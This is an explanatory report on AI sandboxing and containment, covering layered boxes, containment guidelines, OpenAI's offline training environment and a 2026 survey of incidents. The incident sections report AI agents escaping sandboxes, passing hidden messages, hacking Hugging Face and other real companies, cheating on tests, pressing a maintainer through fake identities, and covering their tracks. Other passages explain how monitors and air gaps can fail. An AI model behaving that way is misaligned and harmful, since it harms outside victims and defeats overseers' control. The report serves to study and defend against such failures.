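An AI model only turns input into output, but it can act because other software carries out its requests, for example to run a program or open a file. The innermost layer, the sandbox, controls which requests are carried out. Republic World's *OpenShell And Sentry Watchdog* describes a sandbox from the chipmaker Nvidia that can let an agent read a folder of invoices but stop it from deleting files or visiting unrelated websites. A sandbox still has to let in the task and the tools the model needs for it. A coding test is useless if the model cannot run code, but the code it writes may do things that nobody thought to forbid.

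Sandboxes differ widely in what they control. A classification from March 2026, which TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* summarises, scores the strength of a sandbox's controls in seven areas: separation between the agent and the computer, computing power, files, network connections, access to passwords, permitted actions, and records of what the agent did. A rule that the boxed program can ignore scores 1 out of 4, and a rule permanently enforced by the core of the operating system scores 3.

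The sandbox often runs inside a virtual machine, so an AI that breaks the sandbox's rules controls only a simulated computer. But the simulated computer has to use the real one's processor, memory and disk. The software that handles its requests for them is complicated, and a mistake in it can let the AI reach the real computer. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot hold a modern AI with strong hacking skills.

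The virtual machine runs on a physical computer called the host. Its operator can erase the host between tests and keep passwords for other systems off it, but the host still has to accept new jobs and report whether it is working properly. Nvidia's system adds a watchdog called Sentry, which can quarantine an agent that breaks the rules. Sentry runs on a separate processor, so an AI that took over the main computer would not automatically control Sentry too. The customer has to write the rules, though, and Sentry can't be expected to enforce one that the customer forgot.

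The internal network connects the hosts. The accelerators that run a large model are usually spread across more than one computer, and these computers have to exchange data quickly. Researchers also need the network for login services, software packages and logs. The network layer limits which machines can reach each other and which can reach the outside. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI redrew its internal boundaries in August 2026 so that taking over one job would not be enough for an AI to reach the internet or internal networks.

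The building provides any air gap, and its walls and locks keep out visitors. Electricity, spare parts and staff still have to come in, and results have to leave on a disk or through a one-way link, which makes research awkward. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that separating AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that he also doubted the security benefit would justify the burden for a company that did this alone. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that other specialists thought air-gapped tests might be essential for models with the strongest hacking skills.

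The last layer is the people who read the output and respond to alarms. They can stop a test or decline to act on a suspicious result, but they have to read what the AI wrote to do either, and that gives the AI a chance to mislead them. They can also be slow. When a model in training got out in September 2026, a reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the automatic stop failed and more than two hours passed before anyone ended the run by hand, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*.

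### The 2017 guidelines

In 2016, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy set out what a container should do. Their *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) is a plan for building one, and it divides the work into seven problems. Developers need a threat model, which is an account of what the AI might want and be able to do. They have to balance security against convenience and choose the mechanisms. They have to decide which information to keep from the AI and identify which information it could use to manipulate people. They should also study how staff might be deceived, install tripwires, and arrange the layers so that one can fail without bringing down the rest.

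The 2016 paper proposed layering barriers. The guidelines add that the barriers should be dissimilar and that developers should combine them with an intrusion detection system. Two copies of the same virtual machine would share the same flaws, so an AI that escaped one could escape the other. Every major sandbox and virtual-machine product the researchers examined had had a critical flaw within the previous two years.

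The seven problems interfere with each other. A tripwire should record what set it off so that staff can read it, but the AI may have written part of that record, perhaps to influence whoever reads it. Babcock and colleagues therefore suggested that the alarm might need to censor the details, but engineers need those details to repair the box. One possible solution is to give the full record only to a few trained investigators who have no power to release the AI.

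The guidelines distinguish light, medium and heavy containment, so that developers can match the inconvenience to the danger. Under heavy containment, the AI could not send any message complex enough to manipulate a person. Babcock and colleagues still saw a box as a temporary measure, for testing AI systems while researchers worked on better approaches to safety, such as building systems that learn human values or do not resist correction.

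They also worried that researchers would find a secure container so annoying that they would disable an essential part of it. That looks like good foresight. InfoCom quotes an OpenAI security engineer who explained in September 2026 that training needs many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. Any of those changes could accidentally open a security hole.

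Their threat model has held up less well. It assumes that an advanced AI, whatever its goal, will probably try to preserve itself, copy itself and gather resources. The models that got out of test environments in 2026 were mostly trying to finish their assigned tasks, and some broke into other systems to look for answers. The Super Mario example in the 2016 paper, in which an AI breaks its container only to raise its score, is closer to what happened. It also suggests an easy precaution. Testers should check that each task can be solved honestly inside the box with the tools they provide, because otherwise the AI has a reason to look outside.

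### Gaps between the layers

The guidelines recommend several barriers, and different teams within a company will often build them. Pittman, Espinoza and Crosby (2018), in *Stovepiping and Malicious Software*, argued that dividing the work this way could create a blind spot. They used "stovepiping" to mean developing each mechanism separately and leaving it unconnected to the others. Stovepiping concentrates risk, prevents information sharing and leaves areas that no mechanism controls. They compared an AI in a box to malicious software and noted that antivirus products have long had the same weakness.

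Suppose the sandbox team allows name lookups because it believes the network blocks outside traffic. The network team forwards the lookups to the outside because it believes only trusted programs can send them. The AI can then communicate with the outside even though each team followed its own rules. OpenAI's September incident was broadly similar. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that the company responded by adding blocks in two independent layers.

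The critique contains little evidence of its own. Pittman and colleagues reviewed earlier papers and drew analogies with voice assistants, image recognition and hacking tools, but did not examine a working container. Part of their argument is about whether an AI might restore an "equilibrium" in its environment, which seems hard to test, but the practical point about gaps does not depend on it.

Their remedy, integration, seems to conflict with the advice to use dissimilar mechanisms. If one program controlled the sandbox, the virtual machines and the network, an AI that took over that program would defeat all three. A company can avoid this by keeping the controls separate and combining only the records. Someone reading the combined network and virtual machine records may notice that a new program started a second before a short message left, even though neither event might look odd on its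 own. It also helps to make one person or team responsible for asking what assumptions about the other layers are built into each one.

### OpenAI's offline world

On 23 October 2026, OpenAI reported in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it had removed live internet access during training for all its frontier models, the most advanced ones it builds. It replaced the internet with an offline world built from a large number of indexed and stored web pages. The models still have browsers, coding tools and software for operating a computer, but they use them on the stored pages. They can communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has approved.

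Customers will use the finished models to search, browse and run applications, so the company did not simply remove the web from training. A training environment without these tasks would no longer resemble the work the models will later do, according to 程 (2026) in *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型*.

A stored web restricts what the AI can do much more than what it can know. The AI can still read a programming manual or learn about an old security flaw, but it cannot post a message or reach a bank or hospital. The copy will also go out of date, so someone has to bring in new pages. Agents had already used obscure websites to leave messages for each other, and a careless update could carry such messages into the box, even through a one-way link.

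On 20 September, a model found a way out of OpenAI's offline world. The company then paused frontier training for eleven days and looked for other weaknesses. It had teams of agents, based on its models with the strongest hacking skills, attack isolated copies of its infrastructure. Their goals were to reach the real internet, cross an internal security boundary, and contact agents they should have been unable to reach.

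OpenAI gave the attacking agents its source code, configurations and documents. The company was therefore not relying on secrecy, and the test was harder to pass than one in which attackers start with nothing. 程 reports that the agents used hundreds of billions of tokens, which cost tens of millions of yuan (several million dollars). The agents found flaws in several layers of the box. OpenAI used the findings to strengthen its defences and resumed frontier training on 1 October.

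ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from the company's monitors. Routes that are difficult to exploit, or that a monitor would notice, may still exist, so the box relies partly on monitors that work and on someone who stops the run in time. The result also comes from OpenAI's test of its own system, and Diario TI notes that outside evaluators have not verified every repair. A later model may be better at finding flaws than the agents that did the search, so OpenAI's plan to keep repeating the search is sensible.

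OpenAI isolates the offline world with sandboxes, virtual machines and barriers around the whole group of computers. It does not use an air gap. It says that it needs some outside connections to run and monitor its experiments, and that complete physical separation is not feasible for now. An air gap would remove those connections, but a remote researcher could then no longer start an experiment or see that one had gone wrong.

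Anthropic began restricting its newest models' access to the open internet about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, according to InfoCom. OpenAI's rule was still in force in November, and the company says it will keep it until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". It has not explained what those safeguards would be, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

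### Claims that no box can be perfect

Some writers think this work can only postpone an escape. The futurist Ray Kurzweil wrote that intelligence is "inherently impossible to control", and the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued that confinement would be impractical in the long run. Yudkowsky, who ran the role-playing experiment about persuading gatekeepers, pointed out that people use "impossible" in two senses. They may have a mathematical proof that follows from stated assumptions or, as with most claims about boxes, they may just see no way to do the thing.

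In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) tried to establish the stronger sort. He was one of the three researchers behind the containment guidelines, but here he argued that people cannot fully control advanced AI by any method. He divided the methods into limits on what an AI can do, such as boxes and off switches, and attempts to shape what it wants. He considered the limits temporary at best. He also complained that researchers assumed the control problem had a solution when nobody had shown that it did.

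His argument depends largely on the standard he sets. He considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and writes that where human extinction is possible there is "no such thing as partial safety". By that standard, any chance of failure counts as a failure. But a company choosing between a box with a 1% chance of leaking and one with a 50% chance has good reason to care about the difference. A box that holds for only two years also gives researchers that time to study the AI inside.

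The best-known proof is in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, a 2021 paper by Manuel Alfonseca and five colleagues. It builds on a result Alan Turing published in 1936. Some programs finish and others run forever, and Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program and input, whether the run will finish. Computer scientists call this task the halting problem.

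The proof starts by supposing that a perfect harm-checker exists. Given any program and any input, the checker always gives a correct answer about whether running the program on that input would harm people.

Now take any program T and any input I, and write a new program, B, with two steps:

1. Run T on I in a sealed simulation, where it can do no harm.
2. If that run finishes, do something harmful.

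B reaches its second step only if T finishes, so B causes harm exactly when T halts on I. Running a perfect harm-checker on B would therefore show whether T halts on I. This works for every T and every I, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can do that, so no perfect harm-checker exists.

For example, suppose T goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach suggested in 1742 that there is no such number, and mathematicians spent centuries trying to prove it. To decide whether B is harmful, the checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture. It would also have to settle every other question that can be put in this form.

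The proof is sound, but it rules out less than the paper's title suggests. It shows only that no checker can give a correct yes or no for every program. Turing's result still allows a box to use a checker with a third answer, "I can't tell", and refuse to run any program that gets it. The checker would give that answer for B, so the box would not run it. Such a box would never release a harmful program, though it would also turn away many harmless ones.

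Engineers already work this way with aircraft software, to which the proof also applies because it does not depend on intelligence. They keep the software simple enough to check and reject versions they cannot verify. The halting problem also matters much less when a program has a deadline, because anyone can find out whether it finishes within an hour by running it for an hour. A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, and its operator can limit the number of tokens.

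The main difficulty is making the checker useful, since one that refuses everything is safe but worthless. A better one might approve a chess move or a short calculation. But a plan for a new drug, or ten thousand lines of code, could affect the world in so many ways that a reliable checker would nearly always be unable to determine whether it was safe. As AI systems become more capable, more of what people want from them will probably be this hard to check. The theorem does not establish how much useful output can be checked, which matters more to the operator of a box than whether a perfect checker exists.

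### How much to let out

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considered creating advanced AI inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak. He concluded that a perfectly leakproof world would be pointless, because the people outside would learn and gain nothing from it. As soon as they observe the AI, information has left the box, and it may influence them.

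The operator can at least limit how much information comes out. One yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. A thousand answers carry up to 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is enough for a message of about twenty words, but someone outside would have to know that the answers contained a message and decode it. A thousand-word report carries up to 48,000 bits and needs no decoding, because the AI can address the reader directly.

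Narrow outputs protect the weights very well. At one bit a second, copying out a terabyte would take about 250,000 years. They protect less well against persuasion, since a single false "yes" can cause a disaster if the question was whether a reactor design is safe. Restricting the answers works best when people can check them easily. If an AI gives the factors of a large number, people can confirm them with a pocket calculator or a short program, without trusting the AI.

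Babcock and colleagues suggested that the operator could make longer outputs safer by adding random noise to remove hidden messages, controlling how people view the output, and keeping it away from untrained staff. These measures would do little against an openly persuasive argument.

### Whether sandboxing is enough in practice

The proofs don't cover how well companies run their boxes in practice. Green (2026), a cryptography professor, considered that question in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, mostly by assessing other people's arguments. In his account of the Hugging Face incident, both OpenAI's staff and its software performed badly. One team saw a warning sign in late May and did nothing. When the problem became critical in July, the company rebuilt the box without repairing a flaw that had been public for weeks. He thought the known incidents might be only a small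 part of what had happened.

These mistakes make the incident a poor test of how well a sandbox can work. A company that had repaired known flaws and acted on the first warning might have contained its agents. But large organisations often miss warnings and postpone repairs, and a sandbox has to work despite these failings. According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer said that sandboxing is not as simple as it sounds but is tractable.

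OpenAI has concluded that it "should not rely on sandboxing alone". According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company depends most on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it knows least about whether a model will behave well. As the model gets more access to the outside world, OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment and on other controls. It also looks for signs that a model's written reasoning reveals its real intentions, since a monitor that reads the reasoning is of little use if the model leaves out its plan to cheat.

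The extra protection requires more computing equipment and slows research. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI's monitoring uses about 20% as much computing equipment as the models it monitors. At that rate, a company running models on 10,000 accelerators would need about 2,000 more to monitor them. In August, OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its stricter environments. It had stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and had to examine each type of work before allowing it again.

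### What a closed box can hide

Even a box that never leaks may lead testers to misjudge the AI inside it. UK AISI had given agents internet access in some of its hacking tests because a real attacker would have it. After agents in a small number of runs used that access against real people and systems, the institute paused its riskiest tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute then tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. It was able to resume most of its testing by 1 October.

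A model tested without the internet may look less dangerous than it is. It cannot look up a newly published software flaw, download a tool or ask another AI for help. If it fails a hacking test, the testers don't know whether a criminal with the same model and an ordinary connection would fail too. They can put more tools and documents into the box, but they have to guess which ones an attacker would find.

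Tests in a closed box can also miss bad behaviour. A stored copy of a railway website can show the timetable, but the agent cannot buy a ticket unless someone has built a simulated booking system. Real websites change, break and refuse requests, and real people reply in unexpected ways, and some may try to trick the agent. A model that behaves well on stored pages has not faced most of this. It may also detect that the news never changes and nobody answers its messages. It could then behave better than usual because it infers that it may be in a test, or more recklessly because it infers that nothing is real.

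Making an offline test longer does not necessarily help. Suppose a model misuses a website in one of every 5,000 tasks on average on the live internet. A live test of 2,000 tasks would have about a 67% chance of showing no misuse, and one of 20,000 tasks would have only about a 2% chance. But if the misuse happens only when a real site responds in a certain way, and the stored copy never responds that way, an offline test could run for a million tasks without revealing it.

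OpenAI says that the live internet is unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", so some tests may still need it. A tester could run those after the model had passed the offline tests, and connect it to a few websites whose owners had agreed to take part. Those websites would be only a tiny part of the internet. Many of the models are meant to power agents that browse the web for customers, so if developers do all their testing offline, a model will first have access to the live internet after it has left the box.

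## What AI test environments let through in 2026

Some models reached the live internet before their testing was over. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and UK AISI all acknowledged tests or training runs in which AI agents had crossed a boundary without permission. Most of these runs were hacking exercises. OpenAI's agents twice overcame software restrictions. The models from Anthropic, Meta and Google used connections that someone had left open by mistake. UK AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, and a few of its agents used it against real people.

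### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The sandboxes in OpenAI's hacking tests had no direct internet access. Their one intentional opening was an internal service that downloaded software packages from the internet for agents to fetch. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents in training runs began leaving each other messages on this service on 12 May. Two weeks later, an agent used it to reach the internet.

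An internal team saw some of this in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July the agents overloaded the package service and it went down. The people who led the repair did not know about the messages. They rebuilt the service and restarted the hacking tests. The agents regained internet access on 8 July, the day the rebuild finished.

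In the test, ExploitGym, agents must break into pieces of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents that were stuck looked for answers on other companies' systems. On 9 July, one took control of part of an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. Two days later, agents entered the systems that Hugging Face uses to serve its customers.

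They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI also reported limited use of four accounts on outside services.

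Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the attack three days later. It could tell that an autonomous AI agent was responsible but not whose it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and its investigators connected it to the attack the next day, a week after Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion.

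The agents gained nothing in the test by attacking Hugging Face. Most had already found the hidden answer by cheating, but some had read online that the scoring program also checked the method. They kept attacking for days to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the program did not make. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting answers in unintended ways, so the training may have strengthened the behaviour that the sandboxes had to contain.

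OpenAI had tightened its sandboxes by September, but on the 20th a model in training reached the live internet from its offline environment. The automatic stop failed to end that run.

Infocom lists a similar case at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 model reportedly got round the restrictions of a sandbox based on UK AISI's testing framework and copied test answers from GitHub. The article gives no date and does not explain which part of the sandbox failed, so it is weaker evidence than a developer's own account.

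### Connections left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs that found three incidents across six runs. All six used environments built by Irregular, a testing company based in Tel Aviv. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

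In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

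In August, while collecting records for an independent review by METR, Anthropic's staff found a set of runs that the first search had missed. In one of them, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. Anthropic (2026) then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as serious. The follow-up also found that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which makes that incident seem worse than it did in July.

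The January model broke in after it could not abandon its task. OpenAI lists difficult tasks "without a safe exit" among the causes of the Hugging Face attack as well. A simple precaution would be to let an agent report that it is stuck and end the test without a penalty. This would not stop an agent that kept trying anyway, but it would give others an alternative to looking outside the test environment.

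Meta had a similar case with the same contractor and confirmed it to Fortune (2026). *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving the model internet access. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) cites an unnamed source who said the model, Muse Spark 1.1, changed the other company's internal systems. Meta said the model had not escaped a secure environment or carried out an advanced attack.

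Google's case became public on 18 September, when the company confirmed a report in *The Wall Street Journal*. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* says Gemini had entered the systems of three companies in May, during another test by Irregular. It guessed a password at one company, which had the same name as the fictional target. It entered the other two with login details it had found in public online repositories.

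Google said that Gemini stopped in all three cases once it identified the companies as real. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google did not regard the behaviour as misalignment. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that Google saw no need to announce the incidents publicly because its safety checks had worked as intended. That description of the safety checks is generous, since Gemini stopped only after it had entered each company's systems. Gemini still did less than Opus 4.7, which continued its attack after identifying its target as real.

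OpenAI has also reported an incident linked to Irregular, and says it was separate from the Hugging Face attack. Four of the leading developers have therefore had incidents linked to the same contractor. Irregular told ETV Bharat in September that it had fixed all the known problems on its side weeks earlier.

### Internet access on purpose

UK AISI gave its agents the internet access that a real attacker would have, so they did not have to find an opening. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous hacking activity. It then tested seven models on two simulated networks, in 122 runs. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

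In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the volunteers who maintain the project and used several invented identities to press a maintainer for approval. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted instructions for other AI systems to find. The institute found no evidence that any of this had caused real-world harm, but it said that harm had sometimes been only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being vigilant.

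None of these agents tried to break out of the virtual machine or attack the institute's own systems. The sandbox worked in that sense, and the institute stresses that this was not an escape. But a box is supposed to prevent unauthorised effects on anything outside it. These actions were still leaks, because the institute had authorised the connection but had not authorised deceiving strangers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) makes a related distinction between the company's own misconfigured tests and the access that UK AISI had granted deliberately.

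The task was partly to blame, because in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the permitted scope. In other runs, the agent had everything it needed for the intended solution and still targeted outsiders. The institute had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

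On 21 July, a week before the discovery, UK AISI had published a study that found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. The institute now admits that it judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

### Who noticed, and how long it took

The table lists the cases for which the developer or tester has confirmed the main facts.

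| Date in 2026 | Who was responsible for the run | Boundary | What the agents reached | Who noticed, and after how long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | Anthropic, with Irregular | Connection open by mistake | Outside organisations' systems | Anthropic, after about seven months |
| From April | Anthropic, with Irregular | Connection open by mistake | Three organisations, plus other systems that ran the malicious package | Anthropic, after up to three months |
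| May | Google, with Irregular | Connection open by mistake | Three companies | Gemini stopped itself; Irregular informed the affected developers about two months later |
| Not given; public on 5 August | Meta, with Irregular | Connection open by mistake | One company's internal systems | Irregular informed the affected developers in late July; delay unknown |
| July | OpenAI | Software restriction that agents overcame | Hugging Face, a Modal customer and OpenAI's own research systems | Hugging Face, within about two days; OpenAI, 11 days after the agents regained internet access |
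| 25–28 July | UK AISI | Internet access on purpose | GitHub, an open-source project and several people | UK AISI, after about three days |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Software restriction that a model overcame | The live internet | OpenAI; a reviewer responded to the alert within three minutes, but the run lasted over two more hours |

Victims did not reliably notice the intrusions. Hugging Face caught its intruders, but the first two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. The Office of Representative Casar (2026) criticised Anthropic because the April incident had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic had started its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

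UK AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of getting an alert. But the alert came from general security monitoring, which had flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. An agent that used only ordinary web connections might have gone unnoticed for longer.

The discoveries also depended on each other. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search, Anthropic informed Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told the other developers at around that time. If OpenAI had kept quiet, the cases at Meta and Google might have taken much longer to emerge.

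### Why the rates cannot be compared

UK AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Anthropic's first review found incidents in 6 of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The first rate is nearly 2,000 times the second, but this does not mean that Anthropic's tests are safer by that factor.

All of UK AISI's runs had internet access and involved hard hacking challenges with the filters off. Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and most of them were uneventful. The more useful figure would be how often Claude attacked someone when it had an open connection. If only 200 of the 141,006 runs had an open connection, six bad runs would be 3% of them. If 20,000 did, six would be 0.03%. Anthropic's wider search covered 481 million transcripts and found nothing as serious beyond the seven bad runs the company already knew about, a rate of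 one in 69 million. That rate is lower because the total was larger, not because the models had become safer between the two searches.

Even within UK AISI's tests, the share of runs with unsanctioned actions varied widely by model. GPT-5.6 Sol's two unsanctioned actions both came from one of its 35 runs (3%), so the other nine runs with such actions were among the 43 with Mythos 5 (21%). None of the 44 runs with other models included any.

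These percentages are also uncertain. If the 122 runs had been independent, the usual statistical margin would put the overall rate between about 4% and 14%. But one agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used, so one bad run may have led to others. Repeating the test without those leftovers might give a much lower rate.

Sources also count actions differently. UK AISI counted 19 distinct actions, some of which took many steps. Dubach adds up 17,613 in Hugging Face's reconstruction of its attack, but a single command could count as an action there, so the difference between the two totals mostly reflects how they were counted.

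Putting models in the same situation allows fairer comparisons, and such tests show that newer models do not always behave better. In a simulated hacking task that Anthropic built, the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. In UK AISI's simulations, however, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both sets of tests put models in unusually tempting situations, so neither shows how often customers' agents do such things in everyday work.

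### Ordinary mistakes and stronger models

These cases may show that companies made ordinary mistakes in setting up their tests, or that ordinary precautions no longer contain models this capable. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University took the first view of the Hugging Face attack, saying in IT Brew's *OpenAI's cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox* that OpenAI had been "maybe a little sloppy" with its tests. In July, Anthropic similarly described its own incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment.

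The Irregular cases fit this explanation well. Claude used basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords, and it got out through an open connection that a tester could have checked for before the exercise began. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, cautioned after Anthropic's disclosure that two announcements in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. More companies have since disclosed cases, but several of those cases involve the same contractor, so they are not independent evidence of carelessness across the industry.

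Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos thought OpenAI's sandbox had been insufficient for the model, and that a suitable test environment would be completely air-gapped. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture, told Alspach that agents would keep looking for a weakness that would get them to the next layer. The strongest evidence for this view is that OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws and got back online as soon as the company rebuilt the service they had been using. OpenAI had tightened its controls again by September, but a model still got out.

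Anthropic has also moved away from its July explanation and now thinks its models were reckless and biased in their reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on. To test this, its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and made it clearer that the internet was real. The model generally continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model that had stopped by itself may have done so by luck, because it kept attacking in most of the reruns. In July, Anthropic had cited that model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism.

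The same bias could weaken the defences. Anthropic checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation led the monitor to the same conclusion.

A misconfiguration explains why a connection was open, but not why a model spent many hours using it to attack strangers. The chance of such an incident is roughly the chance that a test has an unintended connection, multiplied by the chance that the model then misuses it. Suppose one test in 100 has such a connection. If the model misuses it one time in 1,000, there will be one incident in every 100,000 tests. If a more capable and persistent model misuses it one time in ten, there will be one in every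 1,000. Even though the testers are no more careless than before, they would have to leave connections open a hundred times less often to return to the old rate.

The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) therefore reasonably calls misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high". Better routine checks would probably have prevented the Irregular cases. OpenAI's cases are harder to attribute to carelessness alone, because its agents created the connection themselves. But OpenAI ignored early warnings in one case and its automatic stop failed in the other, so neither case shows how a well-run sandbox would have performed.

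### No air gap in any of these cases

None of the confirmed cases involved a physically disconnected system. OpenAI relied on software restrictions both times, the Irregular environments had live connections, and UK AISI provided internet access itself. The incidents therefore do not show whether an air gap would hold against a model like Mythos 5.

An air gap would have kept the agents from reaching Hugging Face or the public software registry, but it also depends on someone keeping the system disconnected. Anthropic and Irregular both mistakenly believed that their environments had no internet access. Companies could make a similar mistake about a cable or a wireless card, although an inspector walking through the room is more likely to spot a cable than a wrong setting.

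In October, scientists published an open letter asking organisations to disconnect models with hacking skills from the internet by default. According to Infocom, it had 499 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The request is reasonable after a year in which models kept finding or being given a way out. But to learn how well air gaps work, testers would have to run similar exercises behind them and publish the results, including how often staff connected something they should not have.

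## Why companies and governments build separate boxes

Running hacking tests behind an air gap is expensive and slows research, so companies and governments will do it only if they gain something. Many already isolate some of their AI systems because they fear thieves, spies or unreliable suppliers. Few do it mainly because they fear the AI itself, and a facility that protects secrets well may still be bad at containing an AI.

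### What a company gains

Anyone who stole a leading model's weights could run the model without paying to train it, so AI companies have a commercial reason to guard their weights and research code, whatever they think about rogue AI.

Since 2025, Anthropic has limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. The limit makes files as large as the weights slow to steal, but it would still let an AI send short instructions to an outside machine.

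Companies cannot disconnect the servers that run their products, because customers use those products over the internet. They can isolate a model before release and test it with its safeguards off, but they are in a hurry. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, said that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks", according to AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*.

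Legal risk gives companies another reason to isolate their tests. After the Hugging Face attack, 15 Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its records and wrote that the company may have broken consumer protection laws (Khaleej Times, *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several leading AI companies. A White House task force is considering how existing liability law could apply to them (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026).

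Liability matters because outsiders suffer much of the damage from a breach. Suppose that isolation would cut the yearly chance of a serious breach from 10% to 2%, and that a breach would cost the company 50 million dollars and outsiders 200 million. Isolation would then save the company an average of 4 million dollars a year, and the company and outsiders together 20 million. If isolation cost 10 million dollars a year, it would save the company money only if the company had to compensate outsiders for their losses.

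The threat of lawsuits can also discourage companies from looking for leaks. Anthropic found its incidents by searching old test records, and a company that expected to be sued might prefer not to search. Compulsory audits would make it harder to avoid looking. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) reports that Illinois has become the first US state to require yearly independent audits of frontier models.

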